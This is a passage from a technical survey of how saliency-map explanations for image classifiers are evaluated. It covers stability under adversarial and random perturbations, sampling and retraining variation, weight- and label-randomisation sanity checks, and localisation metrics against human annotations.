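COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A map with a consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.3 scores 0.44, below the ordinary average of 0.55, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on five datasets, using convolutional networks and transformers they had trained to at least 75% average accuracy. Grad-CAM did best overall, which agrees with FASS under a better procedure. However, its maps varied too little on datasets with very similar classes, such as bird species. Most methods scored better on transformers than convolutional networks.

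The sensitivity score treats any change in the predicted class as a change in the model's reasoning. If a model is choosing between two species and its probability for the first drops from 51% to 49%, the prediction flips even though almost nothing inside the model changed. A faithful map would barely change, which would lower its COSE score. Relative stability handles this case better because it uses the size of the change in the model's scores or activations, rather than whether the predicted class changed.

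How steady a map should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on background noise, in a way that varies from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier needs a map that includes the noisy pixels, even if they change with every small alteration to the image. But if the goal is to learn about the objects in the image, the map needs to leave those pixels out, so it would have to be steadier than the model it explains.

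## Measuring stability under attack, retraining and random sampling

Tests with random noise and small rotations measure how much a map changes for a typical altered image, but other alterations of the same size can change it far more. Retraining the network, changing a setting or running the method again can also change the map, even when the image stays the same.

### The worst nearby image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly. They looked for changes to the photographs, too faint to see, that would alter the map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. In the main comparison, no pixel value changed by more than 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

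Even after random changes of that size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 top-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps would share about 2%. The top-k overlap used in FASS-style comparisons divides the number of shared pixels by the number that appear in either set, so 30% corresponds to a score of 0.18.

Deliberately chosen changes disrupted the maps much more than random ones did, while the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the high scores of all three methods moved to a cloud above the truck. Random changes mostly affected small patches and left the map's overall shape in place, so two maps can have a low top-1,000 overlap and still look much the same. How far the map's centre of mass moved was a better guide to visible change.

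Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose what the new map looks like. They altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly so that its map resembled that of a cat photograph. This worked on VGG-16 for six methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, each tested on 100 images. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Guided Backpropagation and z⁺ maps barely respond to the class being explained, but they are evidently not stable when the image changes.

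### Why gradients turn so quickly

The images to which a network gives the same dog score form a surface in the space of possible images, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but greatly changes the gradient's direction.

In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues round off the kinks by replacing each ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

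softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

A large β makes softplus almost identical to ReLU, and a small β makes it bend gently. Between the same inputs, −0.001 and 0.001, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of softplus goes from 0.27 to 0.73 with β = 1,000, and from 0.49975 to 0.50025 with β = 1.

For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn:

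‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

Here p and q are two nearby images with the same score, n is the gradient scaled to length 1, and λ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood. C depends on the network's weights, and d is the distance between the images along the surface. Halving β halves the limit. Because d can be much longer than the straight line between the images, two nearly identical photographs may be far apart along a highly curved surface.

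Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map using softplus with β close to 1 and leave the classifier itself unchanged. This recovered the original maps from altered images and made new attacks much less effective. It also worked for LRP, which the proof does not cover. SmoothGrad gave similar protection. For a network with one layer, they prove that the two techniques agree if SmoothGrad averages over infinitely many copies of the input with a suitable kind of noise. Softplus needs one gradient calculation, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. However, the softplus map explains a smoothed copy of the network, so users should at least check that the copy gives the same predictions as the original.

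The number of pixels also affects how fragile a map is, as Ghorbani and colleagues argue. A neuron adds up many weighted inputs, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. Suppose a neuron's weights are all the same size, their squares add up to 1, and every value in the photograph moves up or down by ε. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the neuron's total typically moves by about ε. If every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by √150,528 × ε, or about 388ε. That is enough to switch many neurons on or off, and so to change the pattern of the gradient. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, and Ghorbani and colleagues found the maps for these images less fragile.

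The same arithmetic shows that evaluators can underestimate max-sensitivity when they estimate it from randomly altered copies, often 50 of them. The largest of 50 random totals would be only two or three times ε, far below 388ε. A search for the worst case gives a better estimate, but the true maximum may still be larger. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee by certifying individual pixels of a smoothed map.

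### Is the method unstable, or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network. They argue that the gradient gives the correct slope at each of the two images, and that the slopes really are different.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) support this view in *SAM*, which compares ordinary networks with versions trained to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool them. The rank correlation between gradient maps made before and after adding random noise to photographs was about 36 times higher for the robust networks. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks must have averaged below 0.03. But robust training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 56.3%, and a map of the robust network does not explain the ordinary one.

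The method matters as well, because smoothed maps resist attack much better than plain gradients on the same network. Instability therefore depends on both the network and the method, and how much of it counts as error depends on what the map is supposed to mean. The truck map may be right before and after the change if it is meant only to show where the score is most sensitive, but it is probably wrong if a reader takes it to mean that the network recognised the truck from the cloud. Covering the cloud in both photographs would help to decide. If the truck score stays the same each time, the network's reliance on the cloud has not changed even though the map has.

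Smoothing can also remove real differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues found that as SmoothGrad averaged over more noisy copies of the image, the ordinary ResNet-50's maps came to resemble the robust ResNet-50's gradient maps, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to 1.4. Guided Backpropagation raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377, as one would expect of a method that redraws the image. Someone who saw only the smoothed maps might conclude that two quite different networks work alike.

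### Run-to-run variation

SmoothGrad, LIME and RISE sample randomly, so their maps vary between runs unless the software reuses the same random seed. In SmoothGrad and RISE, each score is an average over n samples. Its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Two runs with different seeds are enough to estimate how many samples a map needs. If the maps have a Pearson correlation of r, then maps with k times as many samples should correlate at about

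kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose two SmoothGrad maps with 25 copies each correlate at 0.5. With 100 copies the correlation should be 0.8, and with 400 copies 0.94.

RISE needs more samples than one might expect. For the classifier that outputs 1 if a muzzle or a tail is visible, RISE should give the muzzle 1 and every patch of lawn 0.75. With 100 masks, two patches of lawn typically differ by 0.12, half the true gap between muzzle and lawn. With 4,000 masks, they differ by 0.02. Part of this error comes from the masks rather than the classifier. The usual formula divides by each pixel's expected visibility, so a pixel that the masks happened to show more often gets a higher score. If the class score were the same for every mask, the map would contain only this error, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would produce a vivid pattern. Dividing by each pixel's actual visibility removes this part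 of the error.

LIME's random error comes from whatever its linear model cannot describe. For the muzzle-or-tail classifier that error is small, about 0.016 per coefficient with 1,000 equally weighted samples. Bansal and colleagues found much more variation on ImageNet photographs, where changing only the seed gave ResNet-50 maps with an average SSIM of just 0.56. LIME looked far more repeatable when the maps were compared by their edges, because the superpixel borders are the same in every run. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME's maps changed a great deal under faint noise, which they attribute to the maps' sparsity. If a map keeps only a few superpixels, a tiny change in the coefficients can change which ones it keeps.

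Researchers who use any of these methods should state the number of samples and repeat the calculation with several seeds, five or more if resources allow. They can then report the average similarity between runs and the standard deviation of each remaining score. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but does not reduce its sampling error.

The similarity between runs is also the baseline for every other stability test. If two LIME maps of the same unaltered photograph have an SSIM of 0.56, then an SSIM of 0.5 after adding noise is weak evidence that the noise had any effect. LIME's own randomness probably explains some of its low SSIM in FASS, unless the software reused the same masks for both images.

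### Sensitivity to settings

Bansal and colleagues measured how much a map changes when a user alters one setting, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly. The table gives the average SSIM between the reference map and the maps made with the new setting. The learned blur mask method searches for the smallest region that destroys the class score when blurred.

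| Change | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: new seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion: patch of 5, 17, 41 or 53 pixels instead of 29 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion: patch of 52 or 54 pixels instead of 53 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| SmoothGrad: 100 to 800 copies instead of 50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Learned blur mask: new seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

What a low similarity between maps means depends on which setting was changed. SmoothGrad with 800 copies estimates the same quantity as SmoothGrad with 50, only more accurately, so a low similarity shows that 50 copies were too few. Changing the occlusion patch size changes the quantity being measured. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this with a tennis ball on a blank background. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch. When it was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels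 gave a blank map, because enough of the ball stayed visible for the network to recognise it. Blank maps may also explain the SSIM of 0.82 for occlusion on ResNet-50, since SSIM is high for pairs of maps that are both nearly empty.

A small change in a map can greatly change a score computed from it. Altering the occlusion patch by one pixel hardly changed ResNet-50's maps, but the error in locating the object had a per-image standard deviation of 0.12 around a mean of 0.46. That is about a quarter of the mean, although the paper's text gives about 10%. The score probably varies this much because it depends on a cutoff, and a few pixels near the cutoff can change the outcome.

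Dataset averages hide this kind of variation. For LIME on ResNet-50, a new seed changed the localisation error of an individual image by about 0.16, around a mean of 0.30. If these changes are independent, they nearly cancel when averaged over 1,735 images, leaving a change of about 0.004. A method can therefore have a steady benchmark average even when its individual maps are unreliable. Changing a method's settings can shift the scores of many images in the same direction, and those shifts don't cancel. The insertion score tracks how fast the class score rises as top-scored pixels are added to an empty image. Changing LIME's number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

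### Networks retrained from a new start

Training begins from random weights, so two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can end up with different weights. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of image classifiers vary considerably between such networks. They also tested Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The amount of variation differed between methods, but with each method, the features marked as important could still differ qualitatively between two networks. Taking more SmoothGrad samples will not reduce this variation between networks, because all the noisy copies of an image pass through the same network.

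Woerl and colleagues report that averaging the maps of many networks removes the variation. They also used the gradients of 20 networks together to generate images of what the networks respond to, and these images appeared to show more complete features than those from a single network. This suggests that each network picks up only part of the available evidence. An averaged map suits a researcher who wants to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample indicate a disease. It is less suitable for a hospital that needs to check the one network it runs, since that network may rely on features the others don't use.

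A map that changes after retraining may still be correct if the new network uses different evidence, as the two horse classifiers did. Covering the marked regions can test this. If one network's map marks a dog's muzzle and the other's marks the tail, hiding the muzzle should lower the first network's score more than the second's, and hiding the tail should do the reverse. If both networks respond alike, the maps differ for some other reason, such as speckle in the gradient. Masking can also lower scores because masked images look unlike the training images, but comparing both networks on the same masked photographs cancels some of this effect.

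Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index that covers retraining along with other small changes:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

For retraining, Δ is the average distance between the maps of networks trained from different seeds, or of copies of one network saved at successive points in training. An average distance of 0.25 gives an index of 0.8. The maps need a common scale first because, with an ordinary distance, multiplying every attribution score by ten would lower the index to 0.29 even though the maps would look the same.

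The index also gives good scores to explanations that contain no information about the individual image. Sengupta and colleagues report consistently higher reliability for measures such as mutual information, which captures how strongly a feature and the output are related across a dataset. They state that mutual information does not explain single predictions, so its good score resembles the perfect stability of a uniform map.

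### Fine-tuning on chest X-rays

Many medical classifiers are networks trained on ImageNet that developers then adapt to their own images. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much maps change during this adaptation. They cite a chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues that found low reproducibility across network designs.

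They trained DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for the first ten passes through the training data, or epochs, then the whole network at a lower learning rate for the next ten. They compared the maps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19, using the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. In each map they marked the cells above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then divided the area marked in both maps by the area marked in at least one.

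| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting therefore conclude that any claim that a network's explanations are stable must name the attribution method. ResNet50V2 ranks last on overlap with both methods, although they describe the reversal in rankings as complete.

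The choice of measure matters more than the choice of method. Under either method, ranking the networks by correlation reverses the overlap ranking and makes ResNet50V2 the most stable. Overlap favours maps that cover a lot of the image. Two unrelated maps that each mark 87.5% of the cells would have an expected overlap of 0.78, the same as InceptionV3's best result. InceptionV3's correlation of 0.22 is consistent with its high overlap coming from large maps, though confirming this would require measuring the area each map covers.

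The averages also depend on how the study weights the classes. Tuberculosis makes up 4% of the test images but 53% of the weight. Without the weights, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which the paper rates as negligible, while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.127. Pneumonia is the only class where the leading network changes with the method. DenseNet201 leads under both methods for normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 leads under both for tuberculosis and lung opacity.

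The gap between the two methods on InceptionV3 is puzzling. In the standard version of that network, the layer used here feeds directly into global average pooling, so LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ should produce nearly the same map, as they do on ResNet-50. Yet for COVID-19 images the overlap is 0.720 with one and 0.404 with the other. The paper states only that the output layer was adapted. If that change removed the pooling, the gap could reflect a real difference between the methods. Otherwise a software fault is a plausible cause, perhaps the extreme coefficients that Lerma and Lucas found in the Grad-CAM++ formula.

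Even if the numbers are right, two closely related methods are a narrow basis for a general claim. One genuine reversal would show that results from a single method cannot establish that a network's explanations are stable in general, but not that DenseNet201 is "method-agnostic", the paper's term. DenseNet201's overlap scores for LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are nearly equal, but the two methods could each be stable and still mark different parts of the lung.

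The comparison between networks has a more basic weakness, because the paper reports only one training run for each. Its p-values, all below 0.001, come from comparing 2,430 images. They show that these trained networks differ, but cannot show that the designs do, since a second run of DenseNet201 might score as differently from the first as InceptionV3 does. The variation that Woerl and colleagues found makes this a serious possibility. The networks also improved by different amounts between the two epochs. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose from 0.935 to 0.941. Keeping only correctly classified images does not remove this difference, because a network's maps should change when it learns better features.

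Elangovan and Ting want regulators to require makers of medical AI to name the attribution method behind any claim about explanations. This is sensible whatever caused the reversal, because Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are different calculations. Their advice to prefer DenseNet201 where explanations matter should be tested with repeated training runs and less closely related methods before anyone acts on it.

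## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

A drawing of the edges in a photograph would do well on most stability tests, although it contains no information about the model. It hardly changes under faint noise, and it doesn't change at all when a team retrains the network or runs the software again. The randomisation test replaces what the network learned with something random, and a map passes only if it changes.

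### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Adebayo and colleagues computed a map from the trained network, replaced the final layer's weights with random numbers, and compared the new map with the original. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued towards the input until no learned weights remained. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact, with similar results.

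They used Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs and randomised it in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They compared maps using SSIM, Spearman correlation with and without the signs of the scores, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions. As a check, they compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

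The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps looked the same even when every weight was random. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that Guided Backpropagation largely redraws the image. The edge comparison also supports this, since Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM.

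Adebayo and colleagues trained Inception v4 to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for this network and for one with completely random weights, so a radiologist could not have learned from the map how the network estimates age.

Grad-CAM passed the test less clearly than the summary suggests. Its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stay at the top with those of the two methods that failed, so its maps remained similar by that measure. The SSIM windows were only 5 pixels wide, while one cell of Grad-CAM's grid covers about 37 pixels on this network. An enlarged map hardly varies within such a small window, which may have raised the score.

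### When the eye and the numbers disagree

Results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on the measure used. Both methods' maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed its outline after several blocks of the network were given random weights. The maps also stayed similar as measured by SSIM and by the rank correlation of absolute scores. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

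Both methods multiply the image by a gradient or an average of gradients, and the image stays the same when the weights change. Adebayo and colleagues illustrated this by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, which gave products that looked alike.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a white digit covers a fifth of a black image and two networks have unrelated gradients. Gradient times input gives every background pixel a score of zero in both maps, so both rank the digit above the background by absolute score. The expected rank correlation between the absolute scores is therefore 0.98. If the signs are kept, the expected correlation is 0. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input makes maps similar regardless of the weights. They add that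 conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

Edges can appear in a gradient map even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues consider an untrained network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at those of the nine surrounding positions where the ReLU is active:

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

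Here a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere, and k and l each run from −1 to 1. Within a uniform area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, so the edge appears in the map even though the network has learned nothing. Something similar may happen in deeper networks. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that SmoothGrad's map of the bird turns into a noisy edge drawing as the weights become random, but they still count this as a pass because the map changed a lot.

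### Shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues' other test keeps the training images but assigns their labels at random. They trained networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. The networks could only do this by memorising, and they did no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, they argue, the original maps did not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

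| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, though SSIM stays high on Inception v3 | Changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stays visible, signs change | Digit stays visible, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | No visible change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

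The label test is hard to interpret on MNIST. The images are almost entirely black apart from the digit, so a network that memorised random labels must have used the strokes to tell them apart. A correct map could therefore still mark the digit. The strokes that count for or against a label should change, but a map of absolute scores doesn't show which are positive and which are negative.

### Does the verdict depend on the task?

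Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a similar objection to the weight test. A random network can also respond to the only object in an image. If the trained network uses that object too, the two maps should look alike, and their similarity says nothing about the method. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the evaluator tests it on, so it can distort the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld propose measuring the change over several tasks:

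Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x)

S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M. Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. The original test is the case where all the tasks are ordinary ones, such as naming the digit.

They then built tasks where a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, the network classifies whether the bottom half of a digit is missing. In another, the images contain a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a ring. One network was trained to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. A third task pairs two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. A ResNet-18 adapted to this task reached about 77% accuracy.

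Guided Backpropagation did well on all of these. For the photograph pairs, its maps marked only the espresso when computed on the adapted network, but marked both pictures when computed on a random ResNet-18 or on the network before adaptation. The input gradient behaved the same way. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

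Their evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but it refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. It does not show that the method is reliable in ordinary use. The espresso experiment compares different networks, and adaptation may have weakened the filters that respond to baboons. The experiment does not show that the method can separate two classes within one network, which Nie and colleagues found it did poorly. The method also failed the original test in the ordinary case of explaining an ImageNet classifier. Chaszczewicz concludes more carefully that a failure applies to a combination of method, network and task.

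### Why noisy maps do well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two kinds of test that rank attribution methods differently. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the input gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when they randomised the weights, but it clearly beat all three when they blurred the 30 highest-scored patches of each image and measured how far the prediction fell. Several versions of LRP also did well on the blurring test. The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks.

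One cause is that the similarity measures reward noise. If two maps are statistically unrelated, their covariance is zero, and the part of the SSIM formula that contains it shrinks to

c₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂)

This is close to zero unless the maps are nearly flat. A method that returned fresh random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect result. Real methods can benefit in the same way. Suppose a map combines an edge drawing that never changes with speckle that changes with the weights. If the speckle has nine times the variance of the drawing, the maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The speckled map seems to pass, even though the drawing alone would have a correlation of 1 and fail.

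The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, random weights above them cannot make the output depend on it, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of neurons feeding into one neuron with random weights, where every activation in one group is at least K times as large as any in the other. For groups of equal size and K = 5, the weaker group's total exceeds a positive total from the stronger group at most 6% of the time.

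Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP maps barely changed, which was correct because the network still behaved much as before.

These arguments are strongest when part of the network keeps its learned weights. They do not explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same in a fully random Inception v3. Guided Backpropagation also did well on the blurring test, but blurring removes edges and texture, so the test may favour any map that marks edges. The comparison needed an edge drawing as a control and did not include one.

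Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should change when the weights do. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the weight test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (the abbreviation stands for "model parameter randomisation test") averages each map over N noisy copies of the image before comparing them:

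similarity( (1/N) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), (1/N) Σₖ M′(x + εₖ) )

In the example of the speckled edge drawing, averaging 50 copies would cut the speckle's variance from 9 to 0.18 if the speckle is independent from copy to copy. The correlation between M, the map from the trained network, and M′, the map from the randomised one, would then rise from 0.1 to 0.85, and the drawing would correctly fail the test.

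Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and asks how much more disorderly the map becomes:

(H(M′) − H(M)) / H(M)

H is the entropy of the map's histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. A map that shows the same edges for the trained and random networks gets 0, and pure noise gets roughly 0 because its entropy is already high before the weights are randomised. A map that marks a compact region for the trained network and scattered pixels for the random one gets a positive score. Both revisions remove the advantage that noisy maps have in the original ranking. However, a histogram doesn't record position, so if randomising the weights moved the same scores from the object to the background, the Efficient MPRT score would be 0.

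Another option is to change the attribution method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the classes compete by using the gradients of all the class scores, not only the chosen one, and setting irrelevant features to zero. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass the tests. The paper claims only that the maps are "possibly" better as a result, and it calls for checks that disrupt the network less. COSE includes one such check, which compares copies of a network saved during training.

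### Results on transformers and state-space models

Recent papers mostly use the weight test to support a new method. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches, and these contributions serve as the map. The correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 when they randomised the final layer, and changed little when they randomised further layers. They take the low similarity as a sign that the map marks the regions the model uses.

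That conclusion goes too far. The test shows only that the map depends on the weights, which was already certain because the network adds up the same contributions to get its class score. The way the map is built is better evidence that it is faithful than the test result is. The levelling-off also suggests that part of the map depends on the image or the network's design.

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested maps for VideoMamba, a state-space model that processes video patches in sequence and keeps a running memory of them. Their method, also called READ, traces the final memory back to the patches that contributed to it. They compared it with LayerCAM, Integrated Gradients and MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this kind of network. The table gives their results for 300 clips of people handling objects. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in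 the last.

| Method | Correlation after randomising all weights | Correlation with the map for the runner-up class | Highest point inside an annotated box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob (control) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Random map (control) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| LayerCAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

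All four methods pass easily, and the small differences between them probably mean little. Two unrelated maps with n independent cells have an average absolute correlation of about 0.8/√n. That is 0.014 for the 3,136 cells in these maps, but 0.056 if the maps are smooth enough to have only about 200 independent regions. The marked cells of Integrated Gradients were more scattered than those of the other methods, which could explain its lower value. The random control scored 1.00 only because Trędowicz and colleagues used the same random map throughout. A new random map each time would have scored about 0.01, about the same as the best method.

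Mucsányi and colleagues call the weight test a necessary condition, so a method can pass it and still be wrong in other ways. LayerCAM passes here, but its maps for the predicted class and the runner-up are very similar. Integrated Gradients has the best result on the weight test, yet its highest point lands in an annotated box no more often than the central blob's. The methods that passed in 2018 also have other faults. Grad-CAM marked a band of the image that the altered VGG-16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues could not use, and the input gradient gives no importance to a saturated input that the network relies on.

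## Measuring spatial precision against human annotations

A map can depend on the trained model and still put its high scores in the wrong place. Researchers usually check this by comparing the map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. They use several formulas for the comparison, and a map that does well on one can score below a uniform map on another.

### Four measures on one small image

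Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. It uses only the map's highest point, which is a hit if it falls on an object of the class being explained and a miss otherwise:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Zhang and colleagues also count the point as a hit if it falls within 15 pixels of the object. They wanted to test whether maps can distinguish between objects in the same photograph. In one of their examples, the plain map for "elephant" also marks a zebra, and a peak on the zebra would count as a miss.

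The *mass share* uses every score in the map M:

mass share = (sum of M over the object) / (sum of M over the whole image)

The mass share is also called energy pointing or relevance mass accuracy. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) instead reports the share of attribution that falls on the background, which is 1 minus the mass share.

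*Relevance rank accuracy* uses only the order of the scores. For an object with K pixels, the metric is the fraction of the K highest-scored pixels that lie on the object. *Intersection over union* (IoU) requires a score cutoff. The evaluator marks all pixels above the cutoff, then divides the area shared by the marked region and the object by the area they cover together.

Suppose an image has 4 × 4 pixels and the object covers four of them, with scores of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. One background pixel scores 0.20, and the other 11 share the remaining 0.30 equally. The four highest scores are 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and three of them are on the object. A cutoff at half the maximum, 0.15, selects only the pixels scoring 0.30 and 0.20. One of these two pixels is on the object, and the selected pixels and the object together cover five pixels.

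| Measure | Example map | Uniform map | All score on one object pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit 25% of the time | Hit |
| Mass share | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The uniform map's pointing score and rank accuracy, and the 0.40 in the last column, are expected values when ties are broken at random.

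The pointing game depends only on whether the map's peak falls on the object. Mass share depends on how much of the map's score falls there, so a map can get a perfect result by putting all its score on a single object pixel. Rank accuracy is high when the map covers the object, however faintly, and IoU is high when the map matches the object's full extent. The example map puts twice as much of its score on the object as a uniform map does, but has a lower IoU than the uniform map.

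### How the cutoff can decide the ranking

The IoU of the example map depends heavily on the cutoff. It is 0.40 at a cutoff of 20% of the maximum. It rises to 0.80 at 15%, because the thresholded map then includes the two faint object pixels, and falls to 0.25 at 5%, because the map then includes every pixel.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that such choices had distorted several years of research. They studied the task of drawing a box around an object using a network trained only on class labels. Research on this task started from CAM, whose maps tend to mark the most distinctive part of an object. Later methods hid parts of the training images or changed the network to make the maps cover more of the object. Published accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

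These gains came partly from how researchers chose their settings. Some used a fixed cutoff, usually 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the best value depends on the data and the network. One team picked its cutoff by looking at a few example maps, and others compared settings on the test images. Results also counted as accurate only if the network named the class correctly, so a better classifier could raise the accuracy figures without better maps.

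Choe and colleagues gave CAM and five later methods equal help. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using the same small set of annotated images, ten per class for ImageNet and about five for the birds. They then scored each method at its best cutoff:

MaxBoxAcc = max over τ of the share of images where IoU(box(M, τ), B) ≥ 0.5

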